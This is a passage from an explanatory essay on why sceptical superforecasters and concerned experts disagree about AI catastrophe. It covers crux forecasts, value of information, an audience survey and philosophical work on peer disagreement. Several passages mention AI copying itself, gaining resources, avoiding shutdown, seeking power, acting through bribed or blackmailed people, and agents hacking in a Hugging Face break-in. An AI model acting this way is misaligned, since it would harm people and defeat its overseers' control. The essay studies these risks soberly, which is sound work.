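The strict definition of existential catastrophe does not explain the gap either. The organisers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics thought this more likely than an existential catastrophe, but their median was still only 1%, compared with 32% for the concerned group.

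### Whether they understood each other

After two months of explaining their views, the two groups could describe each other's arguments well, which suggests that misunderstanding was not why they disagreed. In a survey at the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing every human is hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned gave almost the same list for the sceptics' case. The sceptics described the concerned group's case about as well, naming fast progress, the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, and commercial pressure on developers to be careless. They also credited the concerned with arguing that an extreme danger calls for caution even when it is unlikely, a point the concerned themselves stressed much less.

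Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned, six were satisfied and three were not. Some people still thought the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that a lack of engagement does not explain the disagreement. That seems right for the sceptics, who had 80 hours, set reading and access to specialists, so it is hard to claim they had barely encountered the arguments. It is less clear for the concerned, who spent less than half as long and had no comparable course in the arguments against their view.

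The project also tended to select sceptics who were hard to persuade, because all of them had already been through four months of the tournament and ended with estimates below 1%. It therefore shows how hard it is to change the minds of people who have already considered the question and settled on an answer, but it provides little evidence about the undecided.

### How much a crux is worth

The groups may have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case the events themselves should bring them together. To test this, the organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all with answers due by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four. For each one, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of a catastrophe if it was. Rosenberg and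 colleagues then calculated how likely each person should think a catastrophe was if the answer was no.

Their own example shows how to measure a crux. A concerned person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, this person's credence will fall to 6.2%. If it does not, the credence will rise to 29.7%. The two possible credences, weighted by their chances, have to average out at the present one:

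0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If the person's possible later estimates averaged 15%, the person would already expect to end up less worried and should be less worried now. An unlikely big fall must therefore be balanced by a likely small rise.

The next step is to ask how much uncertainty the answer would remove. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a credence *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

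which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. At 25% it is 0.811. It would be 0.335 after a yes and 0.878 after a no, so the average after the answer is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878, or 0.769. The person can expect to lose 0.042 of the original 0.811, which is about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues call this expected gain the value of information. They express it as a share of the most that any question could provide, which is what the person would gain from an oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe happens.

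A fall from 25% to 6.2% is worth only 5% of an oracle because it has a 20% chance of happening, and the likelier answer leaves the person slightly less certain than before. This was still a good crux by the project's standards. At least half the concerned participants had a question worth about 5% to them, and at least half the sceptics had one worth nearly 10%. For a sceptic at 1%, a crux of that quality might have a 20% chance of a yes, which would raise their credence to 3.37%, while a no would lower it to 0.41%. These changes are small in percentage points, but the credence after a yes would be about eight times the credence after a no.

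The table shows some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row do not average out as one person's would.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.39% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
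| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.67% | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.78% | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to giving AI the right goals | 5% | 2% / 23.82% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.78% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
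| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.89% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.75% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Questions on several popular topics of public debate, including economic growth and compulsory government testing of AI models, scored zero for the median member of both groups. Some of these questions may have failed because of their wording. For example, both groups thought the subject of AI pursuing subgoals such as self-preservation was important, but a question about it scored zero because participants felt that a demonstration would be too easy to produce.

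For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would ignore it if AI safety researchers changed theirs. The concerned would take some notice if superforecasters did, but much less than if their own experts did. This could be loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people expect those whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only for a good reason. Either way, the question is a poor crux for settling the dispute, because it shows whom people will listen to but not what would persuade them.

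### Why the best shared crux closes so little

The answer to a question can inform both sides without bringing their views closer together. The report describes an imaginary pair, Alice and Bob, for whom one answer would do both. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They differ only because Alice gives explosive growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once 2030 comes, they will agree almost completely, whether or not the growth has happened.

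No real question came close to this. The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI could, in the real world, acquire resources, escape deactivation, and devise ways of copying itself. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the figures for a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

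| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |

If the finding comes, Blake and Yael both become more worried, but Yael moves much further, so the gap between them grows to 30.3 points. If it does not come, Yael becomes less worried and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points. The researchers combine Blake's and Yael's forecasts of the finding into one of about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or roughly 21.7 points, which is about one point less than today, a reduction of between 4% and 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues report 5.35% because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

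The gap is expected to narrow so little partly because the sceptics start so low. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently put the chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1% above 10%, because a 10% chance of moving to 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The median sceptic said the METR finding would raise their estimate tenfold, but gave it only a 1% chance of occurring. Most of the expected narrowing therefore comes from the concerned side becoming less worried if nothing happens.

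Pairs also varied a lot around the typical one. For another pair, Flint and Riley, the same question was expected to close 23% of the gap, because Riley thought the finding more likely than not and would be much less worried without it. Some of the concerned participants said the finding would reassure them, because it would mean evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time. Participants also never forecast what they would think if several surprising things happened together, which could change their views more than the answer to any single question.

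One question, whether the named safety researchers would halve their estimates, was expected to push the groups apart. Both sides thought it more likely that the researchers would not. In that case, the concerned group would become more worried and most sceptics would not react.

### The cruxes since 2023

Most of the questions run until 2030, but events in 2026 already bear on several. Christiano changed his view partly because of AI's new results in mathematics, but the participants in 2023 did not expect such results to matter much. The median sceptic predicted almost no change in their estimate, and the median concerned participant predicted a slightly lower estimate with such results than without them. Either Christiano interprets the results differently from the participants, or people are poor at predicting in ten minutes how they will react to something they have not seen.

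The question about safety researchers is whether three of five people (Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) will halve their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Soares expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Christiano's recent warnings are about takeover, which is a different event, but neither man looks likely to halve his estimate. If that continues, this crux will widen the gap between the two sides, as the participants expected.

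The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to decide whether a crux has come true. The question about a developer disabling a power-seeking AI listed autonomous hacking as one kind of power-seeking. OpenAI's agents did hack, but anyone who accepts LeCun's view that they were following instructions could deny that they were seeking power. Rosenberg and colleagues had foreseen this problem. They suggested that someone who expects AI to be dangerous will imagine an alarming event when reading such a question, while a sceptic will imagine one that only technically fits the wording.

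The project's forecasts end in May 2023, before any of these events, so they cannot show how far either camp has moved since. Christiano changed his view, but he is only one person and was not a sceptic to begin with. The Forecasting Research Institute expects to know much more in 2030 about which side was better at predicting the near future, but it leaves open how much that should count towards estimates for 2100.

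### Near agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed less about the distant future than about this century. They gave similar answers when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. Both groups also expected powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The sceptics' median probability for this was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%.

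| Chance of at least one of the bad outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

Again, each row is a separate median, so the rows do not add up exactly. The concerned group places most of the risk in the near future, while the sceptics spread it over centuries. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked in what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics said never.

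The sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but human control until 2450. They argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also thought that society might choose not to use what it had built. They gave a median probability of 20.4% that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, while the concerned gave 4%. The concerned replied that an AI would not need robots, because it could act through computer systems or through people it had bribed or blackmailed.

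The groups also disagreed about what goals a powerful AI would have. Blake argued that even people who dislike cockroaches wouldn't bother to hunt down every one on Earth. The concerned thought that an AI might kill people out of indifference, or because it saw them as a threat to its plans. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%.

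The 40% and 30% forecasts agree less than they appear to, because the two groups seem to have been thinking of different disasters. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's medians for the various kinds of extinction add up to about 15%, out of 35% for all the bad outcomes. The sceptics' add up to 0.06%, out of 7.6%. The sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about human misuse of AI causing a large fall in well-being, at 4% against 2%. The long-range forecasts do show that these sceptics were not complacent, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

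### Different starting points

The last explanation Rosenberg and colleagues considered is that the groups see the world differently in ways that have little to do with AI. For example, both accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics think it is the claim that a new technology will wipe out humans within decades, since humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned think it is the claim that people can live safely beside something more intelligent than themselves, since many large mammals died out on most continents when humans arrived.

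The two sides use the same form of argument to reach opposite conclusions. The sceptics say that many separate things must go wrong before everyone dies, and that long chains of specific events rarely happen. Yael replied that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival also needs many separate things to go right. Multiplying the probabilities gives a small number in both cases, so the answer depends on which outcome a person thinks needs explaining.

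In the earlier tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that something broader than their opinion of AI influenced their estimates. The evidence from the 2023 project is weaker because it consists mostly of what the organisers noticed in the participants' written reasons. The organisers found that concerned participants put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, and that sceptics wanted demonstrations.

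The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, and wondered whether personality played a part. But nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were domain experts. Superforecasters get their title by answering many questions carefully and on time, and they have mostly forecast events within two years, where expecting little change is often wise. It is therefore unclear from this project whether these habits come from being sceptical about AI or from being a superforecaster. Studying concerned superforecasters and sceptical AI researchers would help to separate the two explanations.

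### An audience of mostly non-experts

Newcomers change their minds more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

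Respondents chose one of seven ranges to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. The table groups respondents by how much they said they had already heard about the subject and omits one person who had heard nothing.

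| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Familiarity made little difference to people's estimates before the event, but afterwards the newcomers were more worried than the veterans. The newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares read the rise in confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. Confidence could equally have risen because people had heard an hour of argument led by one side's advocate and had not yet heard the best replies.

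The study has other weaknesses. The speaker and the moderator wrote it, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted beyond the evening. People who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and was already at about 50%, so the result is weak evidence of whether such a talk would move a sceptic. The fall among the experts comes from two people out of ten and may be due to chance.

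The finding that newcomers changed their estimates more than veterans is more believable than the size of the changes, because it fits what happened in the longer arguments. An argument can change a person's estimate a great deal the first time they hear it, but should change it very little by the tenth. The eight self-described experts whose answers didn't change may have been stubborn or may have heard nothing new.

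## How far to move toward people who disagree

Two people can hear all of each other's arguments and still disagree. Each then has further evidence to consider, because a capable person looked at the same material and reached a different answer. Some philosophers think the two should meet halfway, and others think a person who has judged the evidence well may barely need to move.

### Aumann's theorem

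The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that, under certain assumptions, rational people can't knowingly disagree. A prior is someone's credence before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is their credence afterwards. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Aumann showed that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence.

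Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people both start by thinking every possible bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. The one who sees heads gives a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss, and the one who sees tails gives 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw without hearing the toss described. Both now know that the coin has come up heads once and tails once, so both move to 1/2. Cowen and Hanson make the general point in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, quoted at length in Econlib (2015), that another person's opinion summarises everything that person knows.

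A credence is harder to interpret if the listener doesn't know how much evidence it is based on. Someone who sees three heads in four tosses of the coin arrives at the same 2/3 as someone who sees heads in a single toss, so the listener can't tell which happened. Both people may favour their own evidence at first. But if they keep revising and announcing their credences, the theorem implies that they will end up agreeing.

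Knowing each other's credences is not enough to make two people agree. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be under any of four cups, and the claim is that it is under cup 1 or cup 4. Ida learns whether it is under one of cups 1 and 2 or one of cups 3 and 4. Omar learns only whether it is under cup 4. The ball is under cup 1, so Ida gives the claim 1/2 and Omar gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, and neither has made a mistake. They can still disagree because Omar thinks the ball might be under cup 3, in which case Ida would not know his number. If Omar says "1/3" aloud, everyone can rule out cup 4. If the ball were under cup 3, Ida would then say "0". She says "1/2" instead, so Omar rules out cup 3 and changes his number to 1/2.

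### Which assumptions fail for AI risk

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, note two common doubts about applying Aumann's agreement theorem to real disputes. People may not share a prior, and it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge. The second problem was small in the 2023 adversarial collaboration after eight weeks of discussion, so the remaining disagreement probably had other causes.

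One reason people keep disagreeing is that they don't fully trust each other's reasoning. Aumann pointed out that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias. LeCun's remark that Amodei is "completely deluded" is an extreme example. Someone who believes that will see Amodei's estimate as a sign of his delusion and learn little from it about AI.

The other explanation is that the two sides start from different priors, the sceptics' drawn from humanity's long survival and the concerned group's from the extinction of other large mammals. Aumann thought that methods for reconciling experts' probabilities, such as the Delphi technique, make sense when the experts are in effect exchanging information, but not when they have "innate" differences in priors. If the priors differ, the two sides could share all their information over two months of discussion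 and still disagree almost as much as before, which is roughly what happened.

### The same evidence with different priors

Two people with different priors can move further apart even when both respond correctly to the same evidence. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 20%. They agree that a new finding is ten times as probable if catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 10. The sceptic's odds go from 1 to 999 to 10 to 999, or about 1%. The concerned person's odds go from 1 to 4 to 10 to 4, or about 71%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

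The table continues the example with further findings of the same strength, each independent of the others.

| Findings so far | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 71.4% | 70.4 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 96.2% | 87.1 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 99.6% | 49.6 |
| 4 | 90.9% | 99.96% | 9.0 |

The concerned person's odds are about 250 times the sceptic's in every row. The gap in percentage points grows at first because the concerned person is in the middle of the scale, where the same evidence changes a percentage most. A reassuring finding of equal strength would have closed most of the gap, taking the concerned person down to 2.4% and the sceptic to 0.01%.

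Two camps can drift apart after alarming news without either reasoning badly. Enough evidence would bring them together whatever their priors, but only if they agreed on the likelihood ratios, and LeCun and Christiano do not agree on those for the events of 2026. The findings would also have to be independent, so four news stories about one break-in would count as a single finding.

### Whether different priors need a reason

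In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2006) argues that two people who disagree can't just attribute their disagreement to different priors, because each should also have a view about where those priors came from.

His example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose a coin toss at birth gave one of them a prior of 80% for an infinite universe and the other a prior of 30%. The first astronomer must admit that she would have started at 30% if the coin had landed the other way. The toss had nothing to do with the size of the universe, so learning how it landed should not affect anyone's estimate, yet she treats it as evidence by keeping her 80%.

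Hanson calls the requirement she has broken pre-rationality. It asks people to imagine a view they might have held before anyone received a prior, then update that view on who received which prior. Their actual prior should match the result. Someone can meet this requirement and still keep an unusual prior, but only by believing that the process that produced it tracked the truth better than the processes that produced other people's. Genes don't support that belief. If there were a gene for optimism, siblings would inherit it at random, and nobody would be more likely to get it in a universe where optimism was justified. Hanson thinks the ways children pick up attitudes from adults offer little more support.

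The 2022 forecasting tournament suggested that people's estimates were influenced by something broader than their opinions about AI, possibly including general temperament. People in either camp who think their estimate partly reflects a gloomy or cheerful disposition have a reason to move toward people with the opposite one. That reason is weaker where the difference comes from experience. A superforecaster who has watched hundreds of dramatic predictions fail and an AI safety researcher with technical knowledge may each have information the other lacks.

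The post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes Hanson's argument as "not clearly right" but worth careful thought. One difficulty is that people must use some prior to judge the origins of their priors. An astronomer might believe that her upbringing made her a better judge of the universe, and pre-rationality alone would not show that she was wrong. It does rule out admitting that one's starting point was an accident and then reasoning as if it were not.

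### The case for splitting the difference

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), the philosopher Adam Elga defends the equal weight view, the view that people should give an epistemic peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. An epistemic peer is someone as well informed and as able to judge the question as you are. On Elga's more exact definition, you count a friend as a peer on a question if, before thinking it through, you would say that the two of you were equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed.

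Suppose two friends who regard each other as peers watch a close horse race. One is confident that Horse A won, and the other is equally confident that Horse B did. Elga argues that the first friend should be only 50% sure of being right. If he could reasonably be 70% sure, he could be 70% sure in every later disagreement of this kind. After a hundred of them, he would conclude that he had been right about seventy times and his friend about thirty. Elga thinks it would be absurd for him to decide in this way that he was clearly the better judge, without ever checking the result of a race.

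Christensen, in *Disagreement as Evidence*, makes a similar case with a restaurant bill. Two friends regularly work out their shares in their heads, and over the years they have been right equally often when they disagreed. Tonight one gets $43 and the other $45. The first would be silly to reason that the answer is $43, so the other must have made a mistake. Christensen says this violates a principle he calls Independence, under which people deciding how far to trust someone's view on a disputed question should set aside the reasoning that led them to their own.

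The independence principle does not always require people to move toward those who disagree. If both friends had checked their sums repeatedly with a calculator and still disagreed, that would suggest that one of them was joking, lying or unwell. Each could rule this out more easily for themselves than for the other, so each could reasonably stay fairly confident. Christensen also considers a challenger who disputes nearly everything a person believes. If the person set aside every disputed belief, they would have no way to assess the challenger. He suggests that people may need to move only as far as they have positive, independent reasons to think the other person is likely to be right. On that version, a stranger who insists that the world will end on Tuesday would not get equal weight just for disagreeing.

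### The case for standing firm

Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose two peers study the same evidence for a hypothesis. One reaches a credence of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and the evidence supports 0.2. The equal weight view moves both to 0.5, and it would do the same if the evidence supported 0.8. Kelly finds it strange that the evidence should stop mattering once people have reacted to it.

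His second example is worse for the equal weight view. Two peers misread evidence that supports a credence of only 0.3, so that one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They compare credences and settle on 0.8. Neither had a good reason for confidence before they met, and they have learned only that someone else made a similar mistake. On the equal weight view, 0.8 is nevertheless now the reasonable credence for both. A group whose members reinforce each other's alarm or complacency about AI could go wrong in this way.

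Christensen replies that the equal weight view only covers how to respond to one kind of evidence, the opinions of others. People who misread the original evidence still need to correct that mistake, and splitting the difference does not make their final credence fully rational. This is a good defence of the principle, but it makes the principle less useful as a guide, because two people who have split the difference still don't know whether their new credence is reasonable.

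The strongest objection to standing firm is that people can't reliably tell when they are entitled to do it. The advice to keep your view if you judged the evidence correctly is little help when both people think they did. Kelly accepts much of this. He describes a mathematician who finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture, but whose colleagues all independently call it unsound. He says the mathematician should still become less certain, because even people who are right have some reason to doubt themselves when able colleagues disagree.

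Kelly defends the total evidence view, which counts both the original evidence and the opinions of peers. The stronger each is, the more it counts. Someone with a proof can stay fairly confident when one colleague doubts it, but enough independent peers can outweigh almost any evidence. Nobody in the dispute over AI risk has anything like a proof, so even on Kelly's view, each side should give considerable weight to able people on the other, provided those people reached their opinions independently.

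Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, raises another problem for the equal weight view. Many able philosophers reject the view, so anyone who believes it should become less confident in it. Christensen admits that he should not be highly confident of his own position, but he points out that almost any sensible rule has the same weakness. For example, one such rule is that a person who has thought about a question for ten minutes should listen to a unanimous group of better-informed people. If enough such people rejected that rule, following it could also mean doubting it.

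### Who counts as a peer

Elga argues that the equal weight view doesn't require people to suspend judgement on nearly everything that clever people argue about, though it may seem to. He says people rarely count their opponents as peers in disputes that involve many related questions. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and have also discussed whether humans have souls, how doctors should treat dying infants, and what place rights have in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it and has no reason to give Beth's opinion equal weight.

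Beth could object that Ann can't assume her own answers to the related questions are correct either. Elga replies that once Ann sets aside all her beliefs about those questions, too little remains for her to have any definite opinion of Beth's judgement on them. Christensen doubts this, because Ann may still have enough to judge Beth's reliability if she thinks Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments, and that these qualities help people answer hard questions.

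As in the disputes Elga describes, people who disagree about AI catastrophe also tend to disagree about how fast AI will spread, whether it will pursue its own goals, and how far to trust theoretical arguments. The median sceptic in the collaboration expected to ignore a change of mind among safety researchers, as people do with someone they don't regard as a peer. Elga's argument explains how sceptics could do this without being stubborn.

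Elga's view could also excuse a crank, who could refuse to listen to any critic by calling them mistaken about the surrounding questions. Elga insists that people should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view requires far more deference than most people show. People who disagree about AI risk also have plenty of common ground on which to judge each other. Both groups in the collaboration expected powerful AI by 2100, and each could look at an opponent's technical work or forecasts on ordinary questions. Someone who accepts that an opponent is good at these things needs a specific reason to give the opponent's opinion of AI risk no weight.

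### Whether the disagreement is too deep for argument

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, Fogelin (2005; first published 1985) holds that argument cannot settle some disputes. People can argue only if they share many beliefs and some way of settling differences. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit last year can look it up, because both trust the record book. A disagreement is deep when it comes from a clash between the basic principles that people use to judge everything else. Both sides may then be unbiased, consistent and precise, and still be unable to settle it.

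He gives two signs of a deep disagreement. It continues after people have answered all the ordinary criticisms, and appeals to fact do not affect it. In the abortion debate, for example, people can agree about when a foetus develops a heartbeat and brain waves, and even that human life is sacred, and still disagree about whether the foetus is a person.

The dispute over AI risk shows the first sign fairly clearly, since the two sides in the collaboration understood each other's arguments and still disagreed. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* describes the debate over existential risk as a disagreement about how to reason under radical uncertainty. If that is right, the dispute is about basic principles.

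The second sign is mostly missing. In the collaboration, the median member of each group expected at least one possible discovery to change their estimate about tenfold. People in the abortion debate don't expect a discovery about heartbeats to change their views that much. Koçak and colleagues also observe that the two camps on AI risk remain divided even though both want AI that benefits humanity and avoids disaster.

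In *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, Henderson (2020) describes two common interpretations of Fogelin's argument. The first is that the basic principles themselves make rational argument impossible, and the second is that argument fails because the two sides have no common ground. The dispute over AI risk gives some support to the first interpretation, since the two sides start from different principles, but hardly any to the second. However, Godden argues in *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement* that reason can help to resolve deep disagreements, and sometimes does.

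Whether someone can fairly be called a crank also depends on how deep the disagreement is. Fogelin says that calling someone pig-headed means they cling to a position despite reasons whose force they would recognise in other contexts. The charge therefore makes sense only where people share standards. If the two camps in the dispute over AI risk shared no view of what counts as evidence, neither could fairly accuse the other of ignoring it. They agree on much of what counts, so whether the charge is fair depends on the particular case.

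### More than one midpoint

Suppose a concerned person and a sceptic decide to meet in the middle, starting from the median estimates at the end of the collaboration, 20% and 0.12%. The simple average is about 10%. They could instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. Odds of 0.25 and 0.0012 have a geometric mean of about 0.0173, which is a probability of about 1.7%. Both methods give the two people equal weight, but the first result is about six times the second.

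The simple average has a technical flaw, because its result depends on whether people average before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both people learn of a finding with a likelihood ratio of 10. They reach 53% if they average first and update afterwards, but 36% if they update first. The order should not matter, because the opinions and the evidence are the same. With the geometric mean of the odds, both orders give about 15%.

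The geometric mean gives great influence to tiny estimates. If the sceptic had said 0.0001% instead of 0.12%, the simple average would still be about 10%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. An estimate of exactly zero would make the result zero whatever anyone else said. This is a serious weakness here, because few people can say why they would choose one in a million over one in a thousand.

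Sometimes neither midpoint is right. Christensen describes a doctor who is 97% confident about a dose and asks for an independent opinion from an equally qualified colleague, who is 96% confident. The first doctor should now be more than 97% confident, because two people have independently reached the same answer, whereas averaging would lower the figure. But the two sides in the AI collaboration had read many of the same arguments, so treating their estimates as independent would count the same evidence twice.

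An average of 10% is reasonable for someone who thinks one camp is basically right but has no idea which. The lower figure makes more sense for someone who thinks both camps have erred by similar factors in opposite directions. Anyone who reports a compromise estimate should say how they calculated it.

### Choosing between experts without being one

Most readers know less about AI risk than either camp does. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, how qualified people rate each one's expertise, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

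A novice often can't judge a technical argument directly, but Goldman thought they could notice how well each expert answers the other. There is some reason to trust an expert who keeps giving relevant replies to objections over one who repeats the original point. This is only indirect evidence, because a quick debater can be wrong, but it is useful on AI risk, where much of the argument takes place in interviews and essays that a novice can follow.

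Counting experts is of limited use because many of them may be repeating someone else's opinion. Christensen gives the example of 117 people who disbelieve something that four people believe. The four should probably reconsider if all 117 reached their opinion independently, but the case for reconsidering is much weaker if 116 of them took the word of the other one. Both sides of the AI risk debate have well-known figures whose arguments others repeat, so the number of signatures on a letter is poor evidence of how many people worked the question out for themselves.

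AI risk also has no simple equivalent of the scientific consensus on climate change. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found no established process for forming a consensus on AI policy and proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, start such a process. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors meet repeatedly, use fixed terms for levels of likelihood, and record dissent where they can't agree. Bommasani considers an international report led by Yoshua Bengio and written by 96 experts the best available summary of the evidence on AI safety, but says its main purpose is to bring evidence together rather than to form a consensus. A novice can use the report to learn what researchers have found, but should not expect it to settle who is right.

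Credentials and interests don't clearly favour either camp. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award but disagree about AI risk. Amodei and LeCun also disagree, and both run AI companies. Track records are more promising, since a novice can check whether a prediction came true without understanding how the expert made it. They need careful reading, though, because every expert's record is on questions other than human extinction.

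A novice who decides to trust someone should also allow for what that person did not know. In Elga's example, a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain without knowing that someone has been seeding the clouds. The person who seeded them should ask what the forecaster would say if she knew, rather than adopt the 5%. The large survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 5% dates from 2023, so a reader in December 2026 should ask what the same researchers would say after three more years of progress, and should be less sure of the answer than of the original figure.

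### Acting without agreement

People can often agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth. If someone puts that chance at 20%, the precaution would reduce it by 2 percentage points, saving an average of 160 million lives out of eight billion. At 0.12%, the reduction would be 0.012 points, or about 960,000 lives. A precaution that costs little would be worth taking on either estimate. A sceptic may reply that the precaution would not reduce the risk at all, so it is best to propose measures that also address harms the sceptic already considers real.

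Christiano's worry about theft and LeCun's and Jordan's criticisms of the Hugging Face break-in give all three a reason to want AI companies to secure their systems and test them in properly sealed environments. People who disagree about superintelligence could also agree on holding companies responsible for harm. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, an AlgorithmWatch position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticise extreme talk of superintelligence but say they take long-term risks seriously alongside present ones. A reader worried about AI risk could support much of what they want without accepting their view of superintelligence.

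The two credences support different decisions when a precaution would require large sacrifices. A long halt to AI development would delay new medicines and other benefits. Someone who puts the risk at 20% may think the halt well worth that delay, while someone who puts it at 0.12% may not. No calculation can make such a measure acceptable to both, so they would have to bargain or vote.

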